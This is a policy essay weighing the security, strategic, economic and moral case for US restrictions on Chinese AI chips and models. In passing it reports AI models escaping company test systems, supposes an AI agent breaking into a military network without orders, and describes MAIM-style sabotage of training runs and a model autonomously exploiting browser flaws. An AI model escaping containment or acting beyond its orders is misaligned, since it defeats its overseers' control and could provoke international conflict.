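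Other tests give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have been four months behind on average since January. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on material resembling public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar military tasks.

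In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones in cybersecurity, and its later tests suggest that the gap has broadly held. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model did about as well as an American model from June on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

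A model that is six months behind can still do a lot of damage, so the delay protects a target only if defenders use the time to repair it. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws those fixes repaired. It broke into six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each.

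### Why the models are closer than the chips

Measured in time, China is much further behind the United States in compute than in models. The world's new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American capacity grew at that rate, a sevenfold lead would mean that China has about as much compute as the United States had 25 months ago. Yet China's best open model is only about three months behind. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called it surprising that the difference in compute hadn't produced a growing difference in capability.

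One reason is that a country doesn't need most of its compute to train a good model. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would take 50,000 H200s about two months. China's nearly 2 million H100-equivalents would be enough for almost 40 clusters of that size, although the chips are split among many companies and many are older. The largest American developers use far more compute in total than one such run needs, but much of it goes to serving customers and to experiments that fail. A company that follows them can skip some of those experiments because it knows which ideas worked.

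Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation. They send a stronger model many questions, save its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than having a model find good answers by trial and error, since most attempts at a hard problem fail. Feith calls unauthorized distillation "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and says Chinese companies do it at scale.

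Distillation works only on models that a company has made available, which helps explain why Chinese models trail American ones by a few months but don't overtake them. Limits on chips do little to stop distillation, because collecting a model's answers takes few chips. To stop it, American companies would have to detect and block the accounts involved, or show users less of how their models reach an answer.

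Chinese companies have also learned to use their chips more efficiently. American Action Forum takes DeepSeek's success with limited compute as a sign that controls can slow China but not stop it, and says CoCom's controls had the same effect in the Cold War. Still, efficiency can't close the gap by itself, because American companies can copy any method that Chinese ones publish and use it on more chips.

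Smuggled and rented chips help explain how China can train such good models while making so few chips itself. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Renting also gives these companies access to larger clusters than they have at home. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 per cent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

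How good an open model is depends on more than access to chips. Amazon, which designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls at home, published the best American open model, Ergo, on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi.

### A good model and enough chips to run it

A Chinese company could build a model as good as the best American one but lack the compute to run many copies of it. With seven times the compute, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. Parrack argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because more copies can do more research and more work in the economy or the armed forces.

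The controls may therefore affect the amount of AI in China much more than its quality. That would be enough for premise 3, which requires only that China have less AI or worse AI. In a war, having less AI would matter mainly for cyberattacks.

But a national shortage of compute needn't leave the PLA short. Suppose it took 1 per cent of the compute that was in China at the end of 2025, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill nearly 2,400 eight-chip servers. If each server could run 20 hacking agents at a time, which is a guess and depends on the model, the PLA could run about 48,000 at once. In a war the government could also take chips from civilian companies, so shopping apps and chatbots would run short of compute long before the PLA's hackers did. Parrack considers a similar objection, that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't.

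A chip shortage could hold back Chinese models more in the long run. Lambert thinks the future of open models depends largely on money, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model. A company without enough chips has to turn customers away and learns less from how people use its product. Lambert adds that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar benchmark scores.

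### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to American chips since 2022. Without the controls, Chinese models might have been level with American ones or ahead, so a three-month gap doesn't show that the controls failed. Huawei's lag behind Nvidia doesn't show that they worked either, because American and European chip companies have also struggled to catch Nvidia without any controls against them.

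Feith's evidence that the controls are "biting" includes complaints from Chinese companies. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a lack of advanced chips as a major constraint, and DeepSeek said so again in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. These statements deserve some weight, especially the one in a paper written for other researchers. But companies may complain to persuade Beijing to allow imports or to excuse a disappointing product. American companies are short of chips too, so the complaints alone don't show how much of the shortage comes from the controls.

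Chip prices are a better guide to how much the controls matter. If the controls had no effect, an Nvidia server would cost about as much in Shenzhen as in Singapore. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a fixed budget buys only half to two-thirds as many chips. By this measure, the controls hold back Chinese companies, but far less than Huawei's share of production would suggest. The price gap in late 2026 is harder to interpret because China was also restricting imports.

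Smuggling may have replaced much of the compute China lost when the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of the H20 since its introduction in 2024, or very roughly 45,000 a quarter. During the ban, which lasted about three months, smugglers brought in chips worth more than $1 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. However, some of those chips would probably have come anyway, and H100-equivalents understate how well the H20 runs models, because they don't fully reflect its large memory.

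The clearest effect is in manufacturing. TSMC made 5-nanometre phone processors for Huawei in 2020, until American rules stopped it. Six years later, Chinese factories still struggle to mass-produce chips that advanced without EUV machines. Huawei would surely have better AI chips if it could still order them from TSMC. According to McGuire, TSMC illegally made nearly 3 million AI dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

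Better evidence about the models may come in 2027. In November, the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. He predicts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine months. Models released this winter won't test that prediction, because developers will have trained them mostly before the changes, and foreign data centres have until mid-February to get licences for their existing Chinese customers.

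If Chinese models released in the second half of 2027 are nine months behind American ones on private tests, that would be good evidence that American chips and model outputs had been keeping the gap small. If they are still three months behind and smuggling hasn't grown, the controls probably have little effect on the quality of China's best models. Either result would be harder to interpret if American progress sped up or slowed down, or if China let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

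## Whether restrictions make war more or less likely

Restrictions on Chinese AI could help a country in a war and still leave it less safe, because they might make the war more likely. In the worked example, a rise in the chance of war from 10 to about 10.5 per cent cancelled the whole benefit. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the dispute is mainly about how a chip ban would affect the decisions of China's leaders.

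Restrictions could make war more likely in two ways. First, if China's leaders believe the United States is trying to hold their country down, and expect to be weaker in ten years than they are now, they have a reason to fight over Taiwan soon if they are ever going to. Second, because China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, it would lose less by attacking. If this argument is right, the countries closest to Taiwan would suffer most from a policy meant to protect them.

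### When a safety measure looks like a threat

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A country may buy tanks purely for defence, but they could also be used to attack, so its neighbours buy tanks too. Everyone can end up poorer and more frightened even though nobody wanted to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

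Defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most mental work.)

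James Fearon, in the same collection, guesses that AI will favour defenders in ordinary warfare, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. An invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be at least as exposed. If he is right, an American lead in AI would do more to help Taiwan hold out than to help anyone attack China.

China's leaders might fear the American lead that chip controls protect, even though the controls, unlike tanks, can't be used to attack anybody. How much they fear that lead depends on what they think the United States wants to do with it. Colin Kahl says in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that Washington has no agreed end state for its competition with China. Some Americans hope to contain China until Communist rule collapses, and Kahl warns that such a policy could "stumble into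 a conflict". Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead has no point at which the lead would be enough. Beijing could more easily accept a limited aim, such as keeping the PLA's hackers a year behind, if American officials could convince it that the aim really was limited.

### Fighting before falling behind

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. War is destructive, so both sides would normally do better with a deal that reflected the likely result of fighting. Fearon explained in 1995 that they might not reach one because the side that is growing stronger would have to promise not to exploit its future strength, and nothing would make it keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006.

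Suppose that taking Taiwan is worth 100 units to China's leaders and that a war would do them 20 units of harm, win or lose. If they have a 50 per cent chance of success today, fighting now is worth 0.50 × 100 − 20 = 30. If AI restrictions will cut that chance to 30 per cent in ten years, fighting then will be worth only 10, and Taiwan and the United States will have no reason to concede more than that to keep the peace. In that case, China's leaders would gain by attacking now unless ten years of peace were worth at least 20 to them. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others change one assumption at a time, all with invented numbers.

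| | Chance of success now | Chance in ten years | Value of fighting now | Value of fighting later | Peace must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions weaken the PLA a lot | 50% | 30% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Restrictions weaken it slightly | 50% | 48% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Taiwan strengthens its defences early | 35% | 30% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| The PLA keeps improving, but more slowly | 50% | 55% | 30 | 35 | Nothing |

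The second row is a problem for some critics of the controls. If AI would hardly matter in a war, losing access to it gives China little reason to start one. The risk that the controls provoke a war and the benefit of having them both grow with AI's military value.

The third row shows how deterrence can reduce the risk of preventive war. Once restrictions have weakened the PLA's AI, China is less likely to win a war and so less likely to attack. The dangerous period is before then, when China's leaders expect their military position to worsen but it hasn't yet. More anti-ship missiles and sea mines in Taiwan would make an attack in those years less attractive, so restrictions are safer if Taiwan gets stronger conventional defences first.

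The last row may be closest to the truth, because China is still building up its conventional forces quickly. If the restrictions only slow the PLA's improvement, its leaders still have a reason to wait.

In March 2025 the research group FP Analytics, quoted by Bauschard, warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

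Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from 2025, found the absolute probability of such a war low. In *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the four things that matter most in their framework:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift;
- whether an attack would stop the shift;
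- what the attack would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The country that is ahead, currently the United States, would therefore be more likely to attack. This partly supports the restrictions, because an American president would have less reason to consider bombing a Chinese data centre if chip controls kept China from catching up.

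Fearon thinks nuclear weapons give both countries good reason not to panic. To escape Chinese retaliation, the United States would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. He doubts that even far better AI could make this reliable. Falling behind in AI therefore wouldn't leave China open to invasion.

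But while nuclear weapons protect China itself, they don't protect its chance of taking Taiwan. Fearon himself says AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. China's leaders might fight to keep the option of taking Taiwan even if their own country were safe.

They might also disagree with Fearon. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. People in Beijing also hear American executives say that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

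### The oil embargo of 1941

Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States froze Japan's assets in response, and American oil exports to Japan stopped within days. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last two years at most. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began seizing British and Dutch colonies, largely to reach the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

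The investor Ray Dalio drew the comparison with chips in 2023. "Chips is like oil back then," he said, as Fortune (2023) reported. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* compares the chip controls to the ring of America, Britain, China and the Dutch that Japan believed was strangling it. It uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that time is running out, which can lead states to start wars. (The Dutch withheld oil then and withhold lithography machines now.)

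Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that a state that depends on imports will behave cautiously as long as its leaders expect to keep getting them. If they come to expect a cut-off, the same dependence gives them a reason to fight. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022) applied this argument to Taiwan. China then got more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips from the island, and Copeland thought China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on them. If Beijing suspected that Washington would cut off the supply, it might decide to take Taiwan straight away. In June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist called for China to seize Taiwan's chip plants if it faced sanctions like those on Russia.

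In an August 2022 article, Copeland advised the United States to reassure China that it would keep getting Taiwanese chips, even if it could not get Dutch chipmaking machines. Less than two months later, the United States restricted China's access to both the most advanced chips and the machines.

Chips differ from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. A warship without fuel stops, but a data centre without new chips keeps running and gradually falls behind. China can also smuggle or rent advanced chips, and it can still buy most ordinary ones. The harm is slow enough to give China's leaders years to find substitutes.

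Japan could also pump oil from the fields it captured, but China couldn't run captured TSMC plants without their foreign suppliers, as Pham and Scholten point out in *The Chain of Peace* (2026). Copeland, too, accepted that an attack might destroy the plants.

China's conduct is the best evidence against comparing the chip restrictions to the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan. The Chinese government has kept Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong even though Washington approved them. Japan in 1941 would not have held up shipments of American oil.

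Copeland's theory still offers a useful warning, because it concerns what leaders expect as well as what they have already lost. The MATCH Act's ban on servicing lithography machines would come closer to an oil embargo than anything Washington has done. Without foreign engineers, Chinese factories that make chips for civilian products could begin to fail within a year. On this theory, a servicing ban is riskier than a ban on selling the newest AI chips.

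### Taiwan's chips as a reason not to attack

Restrictions also weaken the silicon shield, since China loses less in a war if it already can't buy TSMC's best chips. Pham and Scholten think the deterrent is the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC. In their view, deterrence depends more on whether a country would lose goods it can't replace than on how much it trades. They argue that export controls force China to replace those goods in peacetime, so it would lose less in a later war.

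Pham and Scholten describe Chinese and American efforts to make more chips at home as another security dilemma. China is building its own chip industry because it fears being cut off, and the United States is building chip factories at home because it fears losing access to Taiwan's. Each step makes sense for the country that takes it, but together they leave both countries with less to lose in a war.

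The argument doesn't apply equally to every product. China has never been allowed to buy EUV machines, so a war couldn't cut off its supply. The deterrent comes from products China can still buy, such as phone processors, design software and spare parts for older machines. Continuing those sales while withholding EUV machines would preserve most of the deterrent. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger considered a related strategy, in which the United States and its allies could prolong China's reliance on imported chips by restricting chipmaking machines. Copeland's advice is consistent with this strategy. But it works only if the Chinese government allows the chips in, and the government is currently limiting them.

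Restrictions might also give China a less familiar reason to attack. American AI companies now depend on TSMC more heavily than Chinese ones do. If China can't buy the best chips anyway, a war that wrecked TSMC's plants would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. A government that cared mainly about relative gains might see that as an advantage. It would be a strange reason to start a war on its own, but it might matter to leaders already close to a decision.

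Pham and Scholten concede that their conclusion depends on when a war is likely. They assume the risk is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. Someone who thinks the danger is mostly in the next few years could reasonably prefer the technological edge now and accept weaker deterrence later. Pham and Scholten also say a working Chinese EUV machine isn't expected before 2030, so China will probably remain dependent until at least then.

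### Four years without an attack

China has not attacked Taiwan since the controls began in October 2022. Supporters of the controls can fairly cite this against the comparison with 1941, when Japan went to war about four months after losing its oil. If the controls had made the chance of war 50 per cent each year, the chance of four years without war would have been about 6 per cent.

But four peaceful years provide almost no evidence about whether the controls had a smaller effect. Suppose they doubled the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The chance of four years of peace would fall only from 96 per cent to 92 per cent, so the record would probably look the same.

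The record can't show that the controls deterred China either. China didn't invade Taiwan in the decades before the controls, and other things may have held it back since, including Russia's difficulties in Ukraine. The controls' main effect on China's decisions may also be still to come, because the gap in computing power could widen a great deal by 2030, and any temptation for China to act before it was too late would grow with it.

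### Sabotaging a bid for AI dominance

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a proposal with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it. The saboteur might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack power plants or data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, they expected neither to try for dominance. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

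Their strategy also includes competing with China and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. It is unclear how limits on China itself fit this strategy. The United States has less need of a large lead if the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, and the theory predicts that China will attack American AI projects if the lead becomes large enough to frighten it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the MAIM proposal "compelling" but objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Unlike a nuclear launch, a bid for AI dominance looks much like an ordinary training run until late in the process. A government following MAIM could therefore act too late, or too early because of a false alarm. Mueller adds that victims may not know who carried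 out a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes such attacks harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

In 2026, RAND researchers proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Their strategy, "AGI Rideout", would make American AI infrastructure more resilient so that attacks on it would achieve less. Burdette and Demelash likewise suggest spreading data centres out and hardening them. This would remove the vulnerability that MAIM relies on. Resilience also fits better with chip controls, because a country that maintains a lead in AI needs to survive its rival's attempts to end that lead.

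Hardening data centres in Texas would not protect the chip plants in Taiwan. The plants are within easy range of Chinese missiles, and a blockade could stop their exports without an attack on any data centre. If China ever decided to sabotage American AI, Taiwan would be the obvious place to do it.

### Beijing's account

China's government says the United States calls almost anything a security matter in order to hold China back. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced the remote-access rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for American rules that apply in other countries. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted,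 according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the argument more fully in April, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She wrote that Washington used to worry mainly about AI's ethical risks and errors, but now worries about strategic competition and cares almost as much about slowing rivals as about staying ahead. Her example was distillation, which American companies have used on one another's models but which Americans describe as a security threat when Chinese companies use it. Xiao fears that security will become a "tool of exclusion" that also shuts out poorer countries.

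The commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay as if it were American policy, although Amodei was a company executive, not an official. Stan quotes Liu Shaoshan, one of the Chinese researchers who defended this reading, as saying that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Amodei's own account of the stakes does make it harder to treat his company as a private business with private opinions.

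China's officials have an interest in promoting this account, and their own government restricts mineral exports for national security reasons. But whether or not the account is fair, China's leaders will see further controls as hostile if they believe it, and the security dilemma will get worse.

The November statements also suggest what kind of response to expect. The complaints in them are about harm to industry, trade and supply chains, and neither statement mentions Taiwan or military action. China's leaders may keep their worst fears private, but the threat China has made openly is economic, and it has already carried out threats of that kind.

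### Rare earths and the shelved rule

At the end of September 2025, the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Without the rule, a blacklisted firm could keep buying through a subsidiary with a new name. In October, China greatly expanded the rare-earth controls it had introduced in April and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology.

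Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) says that China then paused the measures for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year too. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to the same date, 10 January 2027. (The American notice is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).)

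China therefore showed that it could get an American security rule withdrawn, at least for a while, without coming close to war. Under premise 4 this is a drawback, because subsidiaries of blacklisted companies can still buy goods the rule would have denied them. It also gives China a reason to use the same threat again.

The threat has limits, however. The remote-access rule went ahead in November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, even though the truce was due to expire in January. A week after promising countermeasures, China extended another part of the truce. Its general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will stay suspended until 27 January, though the ban on sales to the American military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing may be saving its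 retaliation for the next round of talks, or it may value the truce more than retaliating against this rule. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, China's response will show more about how much it will tolerate.

### Controls as something to trade

If China wants the controls lifted, the United States could offer to lift some in return for something that makes both countries safer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein propose that the United States trade its power to throttle Chinese AI for an agreement by both countries to slow down. They were responding to calls for slower development from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI after AI models escaped from company test systems. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten tighter restrictions to secure a mutual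 slowdown rather than a permanent lead.

Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep the controls while seeking it. His plan would leave the United States better protected if the talks fail, while Salib and Goldstein's gives China a reason to want them to succeed. On security grounds alone, their trade is worth making if the slowdown reduces the danger by more than the controls do and each side can check that the other is keeping its word. Checking will be hard because, according to Vaynman and Volpe, inspectors would have to look deep into both countries' military and economic secrets. This is one reason they expect traditional arms control to fail for AI.

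Bargaining with export controls also requires other governments to believe that threats and promises will last. Washington has undermined that belief by easing controls for money. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Trump had first asked for 20 per cent. Chinese negotiators might reasonably conclude that they can get chips without slowing their AI.

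In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues for keeping safety talks entirely separate from trade. She writes that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips", and reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television had warned that safety talks might be another attempt at containment. Keeping the two separate could ease that suspicion, but it would also mean giving up the main thing the United States has to offer.

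Trump and Xi have so far done something closer to what she recommends. Their talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026 produced no signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Before the September summit, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening to cooperate on AI's worst dangers (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

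In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this. None of these announcements included a deal to exchange chip controls for slower development. A channel for discussing incidents could still help prevent an accidental war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network without orders, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it wasn't an attack.

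## Economic, moral and legal objections to a security justification

A security case for restricting Chinese AI may not need economic or moral support, but economic or moral objections could still defeat it. Suppose American agents could kill a hundred of China's best chip engineers without anyone ever finding out. This might slow Chinese AI more than another round of export controls. China couldn't retaliate for something it never discovered, so premise 4, which counts only harm to security, wouldn't rule out the killings. Nearly all supporters of the controls would still refuse, because the engineers have done nothing that would justify killing them.

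Moral objections can therefore defeat a security justification. But refusing to sell someone a chip is much less serious than killing them, so the objections to export controls may be too weak to defeat a good case for them. The objections may also defeat the case for some restrictions but not others.

### What the controls cost companies

When the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. It also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. Even so, its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier.

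Toolmakers depend more on China. Tokyo Electron made roughly 40 per cent of its sales there in the year to March 2025, worth about 1 trillion yen (nearly $7 billion), up from about a quarter two years earlier, before Japan's controls took effect. Those controls still allow the company to sell a lot to China, so a complete ban would hurt it far more. Morningstar estimates that the MATCH Act threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales, equal to 15 to 21 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

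The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's lobby in Washington, often cites a larger figure, China's 29 per cent share of global chip sales in 2023 (SIA 2024). But the controls don't cover most of those chips, which go into phones, computers and cars.

Lost sales also overstate the economic harm. The Congressional Research Service's older report *Export Controls* explains that the true cost to the economy is the lost gains from trade. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company for $15,000 but sells it to an American one for $14,000, it has lost $1,000. While AI chips are scarce, sellers probably redirect much of the blocked trade to other buyers in this way. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and few others wanted it.

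### When a lost sale weakens security

A lost sale counts under premise 4 if it leaves a country worse defended. *The Export Administration Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, says advocates of looser controls have long argued that companies become less competitive when they lose markets, and that this eventually harms national security.

ASML, for example, spent about 15 per cent of its revenue on research in 2024. If it lost the sales that the MATCH Act threatens and kept that percentage constant, its research budget would fall by roughly €0.8 billion to €1.1 billion a year. This would slow the development of machines that American and Taiwanese chip plants also need. If other customers bought the machines instead, as Morningstar expects, the cut would mostly disappear. Nvidia's research budget is at less risk, because the company made a profit of $72.9 billion in the year to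 January 2025 after spending $12.9 billion on research.

Retaliation can also weaken an ally. If Japanese factories run short of magnets, Japan has less money for defence and may have fewer missiles. That harm belongs in premise 4 even if every Japanese toolmaker stays profitable.

The remaining losses, such as lower dividends, are purely economic. A government can justify them only if the security gain is large enough. One way to judge this is to ask what else the money could buy. Suppose the controls cost the American economy $3 billion a year after companies had resold what they could. At a little over $3 million each, that would pay for about 900 long-range anti-ship missiles, twice the 450 that CSIS gave the United States in its war games of a Taiwan invasion. Factories couldn't deliver them all at once, and Congress would have to raise the money through taxes. Still, if the missiles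 would protect Taiwan better than the controls do, the cost is a good objection even for someone who cares only about security.

### Chinese patients and the offer to rent AI

Chinese civilians have a stronger complaint about the restrictions than Nvidia's shareholders do. They could miss out on better medicines and cheaper energy because of a dispute most of them have no say in.

Amodei replies that the controls are meant to prevent military dominance, not to deny anyone the benefits of AI. In an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said an American company could keep its model on its own computers and rent it to Chinese users for designing cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently. The company would refuse requests for help with hydrogen bombs or with finding nuclear submarines.

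Renting AI to Chinese customers would work better than selling them chips with a promise about their use, because the AI company could see the requests and cut off a customer at any time. But this rarely happens. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere, and OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024. The companies have security reasons, since a customer could disguise military work or copy the model through distillation. If those reasons rule out renting AI to a Chinese cancer hospital, Amodei's reply doesn't help the hospital's patients.

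But the harm to patients is probably smaller than the missing compute suggests. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and running one in a hospital takes few chips. Drugs that American researchers discover can also reach China, as most important Western medicines do. Chinese patients would lose most in research on diseases that are more common in China, or where a Chinese laboratory would have found a treatment nobody else was looking for.

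### Sanctions and people who threaten no one

Philosophers have debated a similar problem with economic sanctions. In a 1999 article, *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy*, Joy Gordon compared sanctions to a siege, in which the soldiers eat first and the weakest civilians suffer most. Her main example was Iraq in the 1990s, where sanctions restricted the whole country's trade and contributed to shortages of food, medicine and clean water.

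Chip controls harm civilians much less than sanctions can, since nobody in China will go hungry for lack of chips like the H200. Sanctions often work by making life hard for civilians so that their government gives in, which uses those civilians as a means. A strategic embargo such as chip controls is meant to keep a capability from the armed forces, so it would work just as well if no civilian lost anything. Many moral traditions hold that harm is easier to justify when it is a foreseen side effect than when it is part of the plan.

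Anyone who wants the controls to slow China's economy can't use that defence. If the policy makes America safer partly by making China poorer, the civilians' losses are intended.

US restrictions need a justification because they stop companies, including foreign ones, that want to sell to Chinese buyers. A supporter could argue that nobody is obliged to sell, since a company that refuses a buyer takes nothing the buyer already owns. But that argument covers only a company's own decision not to sell. In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre defends sanctions that protect people's basic human rights. Preventing an invasion of Taiwan would justify the restrictions on those grounds if they helped to prevent it.

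### Whether a ban on the whole country is necessary

Just-war theory, the main tradition of thought about when and how states may fight, includes a test of necessity, which forbids harm when a milder measure would achieve the same aim. Export controls are far less harmful than war, so a government doesn't need as strong a reason for them, but it can still ask whether a narrower restriction would protect it equally well.

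A narrower restriction probably wouldn't work for chips sold outright, because officials can't follow each chip for years and the PLA can download a model that a civilian company trained. But a countrywide ban is also a poor way to limit the number of chips the PLA has. By the earlier estimate, 1 per cent of the compute in China would run tens of thousands of hacking agents. The government could take that much in a war, so the ban would mainly affect the other 99 per cent.

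The ban is better suited to preventing military dominance if the danger comes from the quality of China's best models, because any large civilian cluster can train such a model and the PLA can then copy it. The ban is therefore easier to justify as a way to limit cyberattacks than as a way to limit the PLA's ability to recognise ships in photographs, which takes few advanced chips.

Narrower rules are more practical for rented compute because the operator can monitor its customers. The US government has already exempted systems that recommend products or videos from its remote-access rule, so it could try exempting medical research at approved hospitals, subject to inspections. Some of that research would need closer checks, because models that help design drugs might also help design biological weapons. Amodei accepts in principle that restrictions should have limits of this kind. He told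 Schneider that banning game consoles would impose too great an economic burden for a measure that is supposed to be targeted.

### Proportionality

A measure can be necessary and still do too much harm for what it achieves. In the worked example, fighting would do 100 units of harm to a country that was likely to fight, and restrictions reduced its expected harm by 0.35 units. If fighting would kill 100,000 of its people, restrictions would save an expected 350 lives.

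Suppose the restrictions delayed a new cancer treatment in China by three months. Cancer kills about 2.6 million people there each year. If the treatment would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, the delay would cause about 6,500 deaths. A government would have to value its own citizens' lives almost 19 times as highly as Chinese lives to call the restrictions proportionate.

Apart from the number of cancer deaths, these figures are invented, and more realistic ones might favour the controls. The controls would save more lives if Taiwanese, American and Chinese lives counted too, or if they prevented the war altogether, and the delay might be only a few days. But the example shows that a small reduction in a 10 per cent risk of war doesn't automatically outweigh a small delay in medicine for 1.4 billion people.

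### Chinese researchers

Restrictions on people raise a different objection from restrictions on chips. Since 2020 the United States has barred many graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they have links to organisations that it says support military-civil fusion. Its export rules treat showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California much like sending it to China.

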